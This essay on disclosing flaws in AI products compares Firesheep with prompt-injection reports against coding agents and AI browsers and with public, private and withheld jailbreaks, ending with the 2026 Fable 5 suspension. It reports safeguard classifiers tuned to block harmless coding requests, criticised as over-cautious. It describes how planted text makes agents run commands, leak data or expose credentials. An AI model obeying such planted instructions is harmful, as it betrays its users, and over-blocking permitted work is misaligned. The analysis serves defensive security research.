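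Interest in Firesheep seems to have faded long before 2013, but the sum is based on a steady rate of attack over the whole period. The large number of downloads therefore doesn't by itself show that the release was a mistake. Some releases attract no attackers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of a project that used an AI model to find flaws, notes that attackers never use many of the flaws for which exploit code is public.

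A tool can also change the harm per attack, because it brings in a different sort of attacker. Suppose the 180 extra attacks a week in the example are office pranks that do $10 of harm each. The release then costs $15,200 instead of $80,000. Judging by the surviving stories, Firesheep may have attracted attackers like these. With a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, one newcomer could do more damage than all the others combined, so the average harm per attack would be a poor guide to the risk.

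### When the fix is partial or doesn't last

The model has so far assumed that the vendor's fix stops all attacks. If it stops only 80% of them, then over two years users suffer 1,000 attacks before the fix and 216 after it under the private report, for $121,600 of harm. Under the release, they suffer 800 before the fix and 4,000 after it, for $480,000. The faster fix hardly matters because most of the harm comes from attacks that get through it, and the tool has made those ten times as frequent. For the release to do no more harm than the private report, the fix would have to stop about 99% of attacks.

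This result depends heavily on whether the new attackers stay. If most of them give up once the tool becomes unreliable, and attempts fall back to 20 a week, the release costs $120,000 and is very slightly better. People who stole session cookies for fun in a café would probably have given up, but someone who wants a particular forbidden answer from a chatbot may keep trying.

New variants cause a similar problem. Say that each fix is complete, but that *g* weeks later someone finds a variant that gets round it, and the vendor takes *t* weeks to fix that too. Users are then exposed for t weeks out of every t + g, and the average weekly harm is

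attacks per week × harm per attack × t / (t + g)

With eight weeks between each fix and the next variant, the release costs about $6,700 a week and private reporting about $1,700. For the two to cost the same, each fix would have to last 180 weeks, or nearly three and a half years. Site-wide HTTPS, done properly, has prevented cookie theft by eavesdropping for much longer than that. Software patches may now give less protection than they used to. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will probably let attackers quickly develop several exploits for the same target, so that a single patch protects it less.

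The calculation somewhat understates the case for publication, because it assumes that someone turns every variant into a public tool and that the vendor only ever patches the latest one. A humiliating release might persuade a vendor to redesign the product, which would make g much longer, but only if a sturdier design exists. Testing is needed to find out whether one exists for AI systems.

### Can the models account for publicity?

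Firesheep's defenders could fairly object that a model of who learns of a flaw and when leaves out the main things Butler and Gallagher produced, bad press and angry customers.

The models can account for more of this than the objection allows. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, publicity raises λ, because a vendor in the headlines bears more of the harm its users suffer. Swire wrote in 2001 that public attacks give the makers of a firewall a reason to patch quickly and protect its reputation, and he counted this benefit of openness separately from anything defenders learn. He also expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. Customer pressure should also be weaker when customers have nowhere else to go, which may be one reason Facebook took so long.

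In the worked example, the fix takes four weeks instead of 50 because of publicity. The objection has some force here, since the four weeks is an assumption, and people who cite Firesheep disagree about how much a release speeds up the fix. Either side can get the result it wants by choosing that number. The model can show how large the speed-up would have to be for a release to help defenders, but not that a release would produce it.

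Researchers can also publicize an attack without releasing a tool that everyone can download, since a reporter can watch a demonstration without receiving the code. But demonstrations and warnings had not been enough for Facebook or Twitter, which is the best argument for Butler's release of Firesheep. It also adds a condition to those in the table, that the vendor should already have ignored quieter pressure.

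A deadline is the obvious thing to try first. In the invented example, suppose the finder gives the vendor 13 weeks and attacks continue at 20 a week. If the vendor meets the deadline, the harm is $26,000, far below either of the other options. If the vendor does nothing and the finder then releases the tool, the harm is $106,000, which is worse than releasing it on the first day. The deadline is the better choice if the vendor has more than about a one-in-three chance of meeting it. Vendors meet Project Zero's deadlines more than nine times in ten. After three years of public tools and warnings, Butler could reasonably have put Facebook's chances below one in three in 2010, but a finder would need a similar record of neglect to say the same about another vendor.

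## Prompt injection in AI products: what vendors did after disclosure

Some makers of AI products have neglected serious flaws much as Facebook did in 2010. Researchers reported the flaws to them privately, sometimes several times, and got no fix or no answer. Other vendors fixed similar flaws within days of a private report. Most of these cases involve coding agents, which write and run code for a programmer, or assistants that can read their user's email and browse the web.

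### How prompt injection resembles session hijacking

Like Firesheep, prompt injection can let an attacker act through someone else's login, because an AI browser's agent works inside accounts where its user is already signed in. In both cases the victims are the vendor's own customers, which gives the vendor some reason to act. Many vendors also share the same flaw, as websites did in 2010. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes Brave calling the flaw "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers".

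Prompt injection has a wider reach than Firesheep but is less reliable. Firesheep only worked on people who shared the attacker's network, whereas text planted in a web page, email or bug report can reach any AI system that reads it. However, a model sometimes does not follow planted instructions, while a website accepted a stolen cookie from anyone who presented it.

The biggest difference from the Firesheep case is that vendors so far have no remedy as complete as HTTPS. A vendor can close one route, for example by making the agent ask permission before it runs a risky command.

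Researchers in these cases also released less than Butler did. They mostly described and demonstrated the flaw, and none gave the public an easy-to-use program for taking over strangers' AI assistants. The cases are therefore better evidence about disclosure and deadlines than about attack tools.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published about one post a day on flaws in AI products, most of them coding agents. *Wrap Up*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, lists 29 posts covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller companies. In nearly every case, text planted where the AI system would read it could make the system run commands or leak private data.

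The table covers nine of the posts for which the date of the private report is known at least roughly. These nine are about eight products from seven companies. For posts after 15 August, the publication date comes from the post's number in the daily series.

| Product (vendor) | Private report | Fix | Publication | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 26 May 2025 | 6 June (11 days) | 11 August | Rated it high severity and fixed it |
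| Amazon Q, running commands (AWS) | 4 July | 17 July (13 days) | 19 August | Fixed it quietly, then asked for a delay |
| Kiro (AWS) | 15 July | 1 August (17 days) | 26 August | Fixed it |
| Amp (Sourcegraph) | Early July | Before publication | 5 August | Fixed it promptly |
| Amazon Q, invisible text (AWS) | 5 July | Reported fixed 8 August (34 days) | 20 August | Fixed it, with no advisory planned |
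| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | 29 June | 12 August (44 days) | 12 August | Fixed it in a monthly update |
| Jules (Google) | 26 May | None by publication | 15 August (81 days) | Asked to see the posts early, then gave no update |
| Cline (Cline) | 29 May | None by publication | 27 August (90 days) | Did not engage with the report |
| Devin (Cognition) | 6 April | None by publication | 6 August (122 days) | Acknowledged it, then stopped answering |

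Vendors had fixed six of the nine flaws by the day Rehberger published, all within 44 days of the first report. Embrace the Red's *Claude Code* praises Anthropic for its speed, and the same blog's *Amp Code* and *AWS Kiro* praise Sourcegraph and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for theirs. Publication can't have caused these fixes, because none of them came after it.

The prospect of publication might have prompted some fixes. Willison (2025) reports in *The Summer of Johann* that Rehberger gave vendors 90 or 120 days in the cases they left unfixed. If vendors had been working towards such a date, some fixes should have arrived close to it. For example, vendors who miss the 90-day deadline set by Google's Project Zero usually finish within the next two weeks. In this sample, vendors either fixed the flaw within 44 days or still hadn't fixed it when Rehberger published.

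Copilot is probably not an exception, even though the patch and the post came out on the same day. Wiz, a security company, notes that the patch was part of Microsoft's regular monthly release, so Rehberger probably timed the post to the patch. With only nine cases, it would be easy to miss a modest effect, and some vendors may hurry from the start because they know a researcher tends to publish.

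Publication had a clearer effect on what Amazon told its customers. Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* says that AWS asked Rehberger to wait four weeks so it could assign a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and then decided that the flaw didn't qualify. AWS also planned no advisory for the invisible-text flaw. But on 7 October, seven weeks after the posts, it issued a bulletin covering both flaws. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) begins by naming Rehberger's series and tells users which versions are safe. Developers run these tools on their own machines, so some may have needed the bulletin to know that they should update.

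AWS has since assigned CVEs to similar flaws, including a prompt injection flaw in another Amazon tool (*CVE-2026-18655*, 2026) and flaws in the Amazon Q plugins (*CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*). Rehberger's posts may have contributed to this change, but over a year AWS could have changed its practice for other reasons.

Three vendors had no fix when Rehberger published. Willison thought that most of the unfixed flaws in the series could not be fixed without making the tool much less useful. That is plausible for Devin. Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* recommends that Cognition block outgoing connections by default, which would seriously limit an agent that people use to look things up on the web.

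The case for publishing is less convincing for Jules, whose underlying Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says Rehberger first reported this behaviour in February 2024 and Google accepted it as a valid bug. A remedy existed, since Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* says OpenAI had dealt with the same problem in its models, apparently the only vendor to do so. Yet after more than four months of publicity, Rehberger's December 2025 slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, still listed the problem as open and showed it affecting a second Google product, Antigravity.

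Cline's response to a reported flaw looks like plain neglect. The tool displayed images from untrusted websites in a way that could leak private files. Microsoft had promptly fixed a similar flaw in one of its products the year before. Embrace the Red's *Cline* describes how, after the report had gone 35 days without a reply, someone opened a public ticket pointing out that nobody was looking at security reports. Cline closed the ticket the same day but did not discuss or fix the flaw.

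Rehberger was fairly careful about what he released. He left the core of the attack out of the Cline post because the flaw was still open, although he included working examples for Devin and Jules. In the last post he demonstrated a virus that could spread between coding agents using flaws in Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro, all of which had fixes by then.

### Private reports and the speed of fixes

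In other cases the finder reported a flaw privately and published only after the vendor had fixed it. The best known is EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's data without the user clicking anything. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot*, Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May.

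heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* puts the wait at about five months and reports Microsoft as saying that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. The official record, GCVE (2025), also lists no exploitation. If that is right, the slow repair did no harm, whereas publishing in February could have done a great deal.

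The table compares EchoLeak with three other private reports. The dates for Cursor come from CyberScoop, those for Gemini Enterprise from SC Media, and those for CoSnitch, a set of flaws in Microsoft's consumer assistant, from The Hacker News.

| Product | Private report | Fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, a coding tool | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 1 day |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
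| Gemini Enterprise (Google) | June 2025 | By November 2025 | About 5 months |
| Copilot Personal (CoSnitch) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

Three of these four fixes took much longer than those in Rehberger's sample. His reputation for publishing may not explain the difference, because the repairs were probably not equally hard. Most of the quick ones made the agent ask before it ran a command or changed its own settings. The researchers who found the Gemini Enterprise flaw said Google had addressed the way the product confused instructions with content, which is probably harder.

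Aim Labs privately reported both the Cursor flaw and EchoLeak. Cursor fixed its flaw in a day, while Microsoft took at least four months to fix EchoLeak. But Cursor wasn't always fast. In December 2025 the security company Mindgard reported that just opening a malicious project could let an attacker run code on a developer's machine. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* says the flaw remained after more than six months and 197 new versions, so Mindgard published it. This was an ordinary software flaw that didn't involve prompt injection, so AI doesn't explain the delay. Waits varied this much even with the same finder or the same vendor, so I would not expect a handful of cases to isolate the effect of a deadline.

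Researchers also have more reason to write about vendors who ignored them. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that one aim of the series was to draw attention to unresponsive vendors. Three unfixed flaws out of nine therefore doesn't show how often vendors ignore private reports in general. The same selection probably makes publication look less effective than it is. Rehberger's series is less skewed than most because he published the quick successes too.

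### Cline in 2026

The best evidence that publication can work comes from Cline, which had left Rehberger's report unanswered. In December 2025 it added an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could plant instructions in a report and reach, through the agent, the credentials Cline used to release software to millions of developers.

adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, gives the dates. The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, then tried a Cline developer, the chief executive and the company's email address again. The only response was a ticket number. On 9 February, after 39 days, the researcher published the flaw, and Cline removed the agent the same day. It later called its response time "unacceptable" and agreed that a fix shouldn't have needed public disclosure.

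That timing is hard to explain without the publication. Like GitHub in 2010, Cline could fix the problem quickly once somebody there paid attention. It also had an unusually strong reason to act, because the flaw exposed its own release credentials as well as its users.

But an attacker may have got in first. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's release system failed in ways that suggested tampering. On 10 February an anonymous person claimed to hold working Cline credentials. Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong token. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed an extra program on users' machines. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

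adnanthekhan presumes that the intruder used the same flaw, though nobody has established this. If so, the theft probably happened before publication, and the long wait made matters worse. With a two-week deadline and the same reaction from Cline, the flaw would have been gone by mid-January, before the first signs of tampering.

A public tool may also have helped the intruder. The researcher had earlier released Cacheract, an open-source program that automates part of this kind of attack, and the failures in Cline's system matched the traces Cacheract leaves. A blog post, rather than the tool, got the flaw fixed.

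Cline continued to neglect its security reports despite earlier publicity. Rehberger had complained about Cline's handling of reports in August 2025, and Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) described in November a flaw that Mindgard had reported in August. Cline had also not acted on the security company Aikido's public description of the same kind of misconfiguration. CyberScoop reports that Google fixed an instance in its Gemini CLI coding tool after Aikido told it privately.

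### Windsurf and Comet

Publication had less effect at Windsurf, another coding tool. The security company Tenable emailed Windsurf on 15 July 2025 about a flaw that let planted text make the tool leak data, and wrote again eight days later. A second company, HiddenLayer (2025), reported a similar flaw on 1 August and had heard nothing by mid-September.

In the meantime, Rehberger had published four posts about Windsurf, so anyone at the company who followed security news had good reason to check for vulnerability reports. HiddenLayer published on 17 October without receiving a reply, and Tenable published its own account while no fix was available.

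The following April, the security company OX Security disclosed flaws in several AI coding tools, including Windsurf. According to PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)*, Windsurf was the only one that an attacker could exploit without any action by the user. This flaw was different from the earlier ones, so it doesn't prove that the company ignored them. But it is some evidence that the bad press of 2025 didn't lead to a sturdier design.

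Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, responded to reports, but its fixes did not end the problem. It knew about the danger before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a private security test, commissioned by Perplexity, in which four kinds of prompt injection could extract a user's private data from Gmail. Commissioning that test was more than many vendors did.

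After the launch, researchers at Brave found that Comet's assistant would follow instructions contained in a web page when its user asked about the page. Brave reported this to Perplexity and published it in August 2025 in Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, so announcing a repair would have been as misleading as it was when GitHub left a cookie unmarked. GitHub needed only one more change to stop Firesheep, but Comet had other routes left to close. PPC Land reported that on 1 October Brave found that instructions hidden in screenshots also worked. Perplexity had reportedly dismissed another set of reports about Comet as having "no security impact".

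Brave competes with Perplexity and was building its own browsing agent, so it stood to gain from publicity in a way that an independent researcher wouldn't. That is a reason to be a little careful with its account of how Perplexity behaved. Brave's commercial interest doesn't make its findings wrong, and may even have made it a better tester.

The Comet disclosures may have done more good at other companies. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its own AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas. This is Brave's own assessment of its influence, but a table of fix times would not show this kind of benefit. Websites had no new defence to learn from Firesheep, since HTTPS was already well known. Makers of AI browsers are still working out how to defend them well, so a detailed write-up can help a vendor that hasn't released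 its product yet.

### Reports that never reached the right person

Some of the delay came from the reporting process rather than from incentives or engineering. Rehberger had trouble finding out where to report the flaws in Amazon Q. He began with an email address on the project's GitHub page, and AWS then sent him to its official reporting programme, which did not yet cover its AI products. Adding them took a few more days. AWS is a huge company with a professional security team, so smaller vendors are unlikely to do better on average. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to disclose a flaw.

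Vendors put other reports in the wrong category. Rehberger told Anthropic about a way to make Claude send its user's data to an attacker, which the company at first dismissed as a "model safety" matter outside its reporting programme. After public discussion, it accepted the report as a valid security issue on 30 October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. Publicity changed Anthropic's decision, but accepting a report is only a necessary step towards a fix.

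Researchers showed that planted text could turn Salesforce's Einstein assistant against a company's own sales staff. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on it. The researchers' site, mbgsec, lists the outcome as a ticket closed after more than 90 days.

In cases like these, going public is partly a way of getting someone with authority to read the report, but it is risky because attackers read it too. If Cline had had someone checking its inbox for reports, it might have removed its bug-sorting agent in the first week of January, without any publicity. Cline has since promised to handle private reports promptly, and the next one it receives will show whether the embarrassment of February had a lasting effect.

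## Jailbreaks made public, reported privately and withheld

Vendors have less reason to fix jailbreaks than prompt injection, because the people jailbreaks put at risk are mostly not their customers. They have still responded to jailbreaks, sometimes within hours. But the most drastic response so far followed a report that was never published. After a US government order, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone.

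### The jailbreaks of 2023

People began swapping jailbreaks online within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared over the following year on sites such as Reddit and Discord, and tested them on forbidden questions in 13 categories. The five most effective succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days.

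That jailbreak's persistence suggests that publication doesn't reliably force fixes, since OpenAI could have found it on forums that anybody could search. But the 240 days measures only how long people had been sharing the text, and the researchers didn't test it on each of those days. OpenAI does seem to have acted eventually, because many of the jailbreaks failed on a version of GPT-3.5 that it released in November 2023, nearly a year after the first ones appeared.

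The attackers were adapting too. The study found 28 accounts that had kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. OpenAI therefore faced changing attacks, whereas Facebook's flaw stayed the same until Facebook fixed it.

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, along with code that generated jailbreaks automatically. They developed the attacks on open-weight models, but many also worked on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and up to 66% against Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% against Anthropic's Claude.

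The team told the companies before publishing. Knight (2023) reported in *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the examples in the paper but had no general defence. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, then sent Knight new examples that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands more.

The researchers defended the release much as Butler had defended Firesheep, writing that similar methods were already in the literature and that any dedicated team could have worked this one out. Their argument was weaker than Butler's, because even experts were surprised that such attacks carried over to commercial models. But the code was more useful to defenders than Firesheep, because other researchers adopted it as a standard test for new defences. Running it took programming skill and a powerful graphics processor, so few newcomers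 used it directly, although anyone could copy the text it produced.

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known public jailbreaker is a pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who regularly posts jailbreaks of major new models within a day or two of their release. In May 2024 Pliny released a customised version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in, probably the closest thing to a Firesheep for AI. Users only had to open it and type. According to Futurism's *Hacker Releases Jailbroken "Godmode" Version of ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI soon took action against it for violating the company's policies.

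OpenAI acted faster than GitHub, which took two days in 2010, but it did so by removing the tool, and that does not fix the weakness. A vendor can end the embarrassment by deleting an attack tool that runs on its own servers, but Facebook could not delete Firesheep, which ran on the attacker's own laptop.

A vendor can do even less about a jailbreak of an open-weight model, because it can't patch the copies people have already downloaded. On 6 August 2025 Pliny announced a jailbreak of GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI had just released, and claimed to have got answers about drugs, weapons and malware. OpenAI could use the finding to improve its next release. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) notes that OpenAI was offering $500,000 in a challenge for researchers who reported new risks in these models. Pliny posted the findings publicly anyway.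 The money evidently wasn't enough of an incentive, though a jailbreak of a familiar kind might not have counted as a new risk.

OpenAI had said that the models resisted jailbreaks in standard tests about as well as o4-mini, one of its closed models. The public learned from the post that someone had jailbroken the models on the first day, which suggested that these tests were not a very good guide to what a determined person could do.

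Pliny's claims are hard to judge, however, as the one about Claude Fable 5 shows. Anthropic released that model on 9 June 2026, and Pliny soon claimed to have made it produce harmful material on hacking and chemistry. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt (its developer's standing instructions), which Anthropic did not confirm was genuine. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was less sceptical and said that people had got past the model's restrictions "within days".

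Nobody had this sort of argument about Firesheep, because a user who double-clicked on a stranger's name either got into that person's account or didn't. A screenshot of a chatbot discussing a forbidden subject proves much less, since the answer may be wrong or may contain nothing that an older model or a library book wouldn't. A vendor can therefore dispute a public jailbreak in a way that Facebook could not dispute session hijacking, so publication probably creates less pressure.

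### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguard classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

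Anthropic had also been open about the limits of this approach. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that outside and internal teams, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the company expected someone to find one eventually and thought no vendor could currently prevent narrower jailbreaks.

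Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found such a jailbreak within days. The main events that followed, with times in US Eastern Time, were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
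| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the account of a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations have Mythos 5 back |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public with a new classifier |

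The order applied only to foreign nationals, who could not use either model without government approval. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals, so it decided that the only way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone.

### How the report reached officials

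*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest reconstruction of the episode, reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. In this account, the government found out almost by accident, when Jassy mentioned the Amazon researchers' findings on a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. The officials suggested telling Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models were a worry.

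Other accounts make the disclosure sound more deliberate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share its report, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) repeats a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If that is true, Amazon's report was closer to a commissioned test than to a private report that got out by accident.

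Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters story, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Kessler, an export control official, would not tell a congresswoman whether Jassy had raised concerns, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported.

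The Amazon report may not have been the main cause. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos than officials had approved. If the agency already wanted controls, the jailbreak may only have given officials a reason to act, and another event might have done the same.

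Public claims may also have contributed to the order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says that officials were reportedly alarmed both by Amazon's findings and by another researcher who claimed to have jailbroken the model. It doesn't name the researcher, but the description fits Pliny. If it was Pliny, the order was a response to both a private report and a public boast, and their effects can't be cleanly separated.

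### Was the finding serious?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side in a post the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that, according to the post, Amodei defended himself by saying the jailbreak wasn't serious. Sacks said Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and denied that Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models had anything to do with the decision.

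IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises Politico's reporting that other officials, speaking anonymously, called the controls a "last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same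 demonstration.

Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion, so outside opinion matters. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She seems to have been the only outside expert to read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used known flaws in open-source code and others they had planted themselves. She says they got their results by making requests that any programmer defending a system would make, then carrying out several manual steps. She concludes that no one could meaningfully fix this behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

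About 100 security professionals then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous in itself. Most of the signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence about the models' value to defenders than about the jailbreak.

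Moussouris and Anthropic have the stronger technical argument. If eight other models can do what the jailbroken model did, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. The government could still reply that it was worried about what might come next. Only Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from a far more dangerous model, and a plain request had got a little way past them. That was a reasonable cause for concern and further testing, but a poor reason to demand, as officials reportedly did, safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts told Herrera and Nolan that no known technique can provide them.

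Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the authorities it relied on were not designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export controls on AI may be justified, wanted them to come from a transparent process with consistent standards. He told CyberScoop that the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic.

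### What forced the fix?

When Fable 5 came back, it had a new classifier trained to block the technique the Amazon researchers had used. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, a figure that does not cover other jailbreaks. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say in its announcement how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the earlier post had predicted exactly this. She also thought that every US developer would now feel pressure to block too much, for fear of receiving an order of its own. The complaint deserves some weight because Fable 5 was already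 over-cautious enough that security workers joked about it on launch day.

Amazon's report gave Anthropic the information it needed to build the classifier, but it was probably the government's order to stop selling the model to foreigners that made Anthropic build it. Anthropic knew about the jailbreak before the order and, if Sacks is right, had refused to fix it. Judging by its own statements, it considered the behaviour routine defensive work, so it had little reason to annoy its customers by blocking it. It had a fix within 18 days of the order.

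Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, describes a fairly explicit exchange in which the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement and Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, adds that Anthropic opened a channel for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

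But the private report had little time to work. Fable 5 had been out for three days when the order came, so Anthropic can't have had the report for longer than that. Even Anthropic's quick fix for Claude Code the year before had taken 11 days. The company might well have covered Amazon's technique in a routine update to its classifiers by August. The order made the fix come sooner, but there is no way to know whether Anthropic would have made it anyway.

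Publicity does not deserve the credit either, because most of the press coverage came after the order and the experts who spoke up were mainly asking the government to back down. In 2010 the press and campaigners wanted Facebook to encrypt its site, whereas in June 2026 the security community's loudest demand was that Anthropic be allowed to sell the model unchanged.

A government order that takes the product off the market gives the vendor a reason to fix jailbreaks quickly that it would otherwise lack, because it loses sales every day it delays, regardless of who the jailbreaks might have harmed. The state is therefore much better placed to get jailbreaks fixed than a hacker who releases a browser add-on like Firesheep.

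The state isn't necessarily good at choosing which flaws to fix. Nobody disputed in 2010 that session hijacking was a real flaw or that HTTPS would stop it, so pressure on websites was unlikely to lead to the wrong fix. With Fable 5, the people who knew most about the finding doubted that there was anything to fix. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made its order necessary.

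The episode may also make people more reluctant to share findings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told reporters that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had shown the report to Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", and Kahn notes a suggestion that this contributed to the order. A careful vendor should ask an independent expert to check a disputed finding, and it would be unfortunate if the episode discouraged others from doing so.

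The shutdown made disclosure safer. Moussouris described the technique openly within days, and newspapers repeated it, more than two weeks before the new classifier was ready. Normally that would have been full disclosure of an unfixed jailbreak, but Fable 5 was offline, so nobody could use the technique on it. The other models that could do the same work mostly didn't need a jailbreak.

### Withholding a jailbreak

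In July 2026 Pliny departed from years of habit. After claiming to have found a universal jailbreak, Pliny decided not to publish it.

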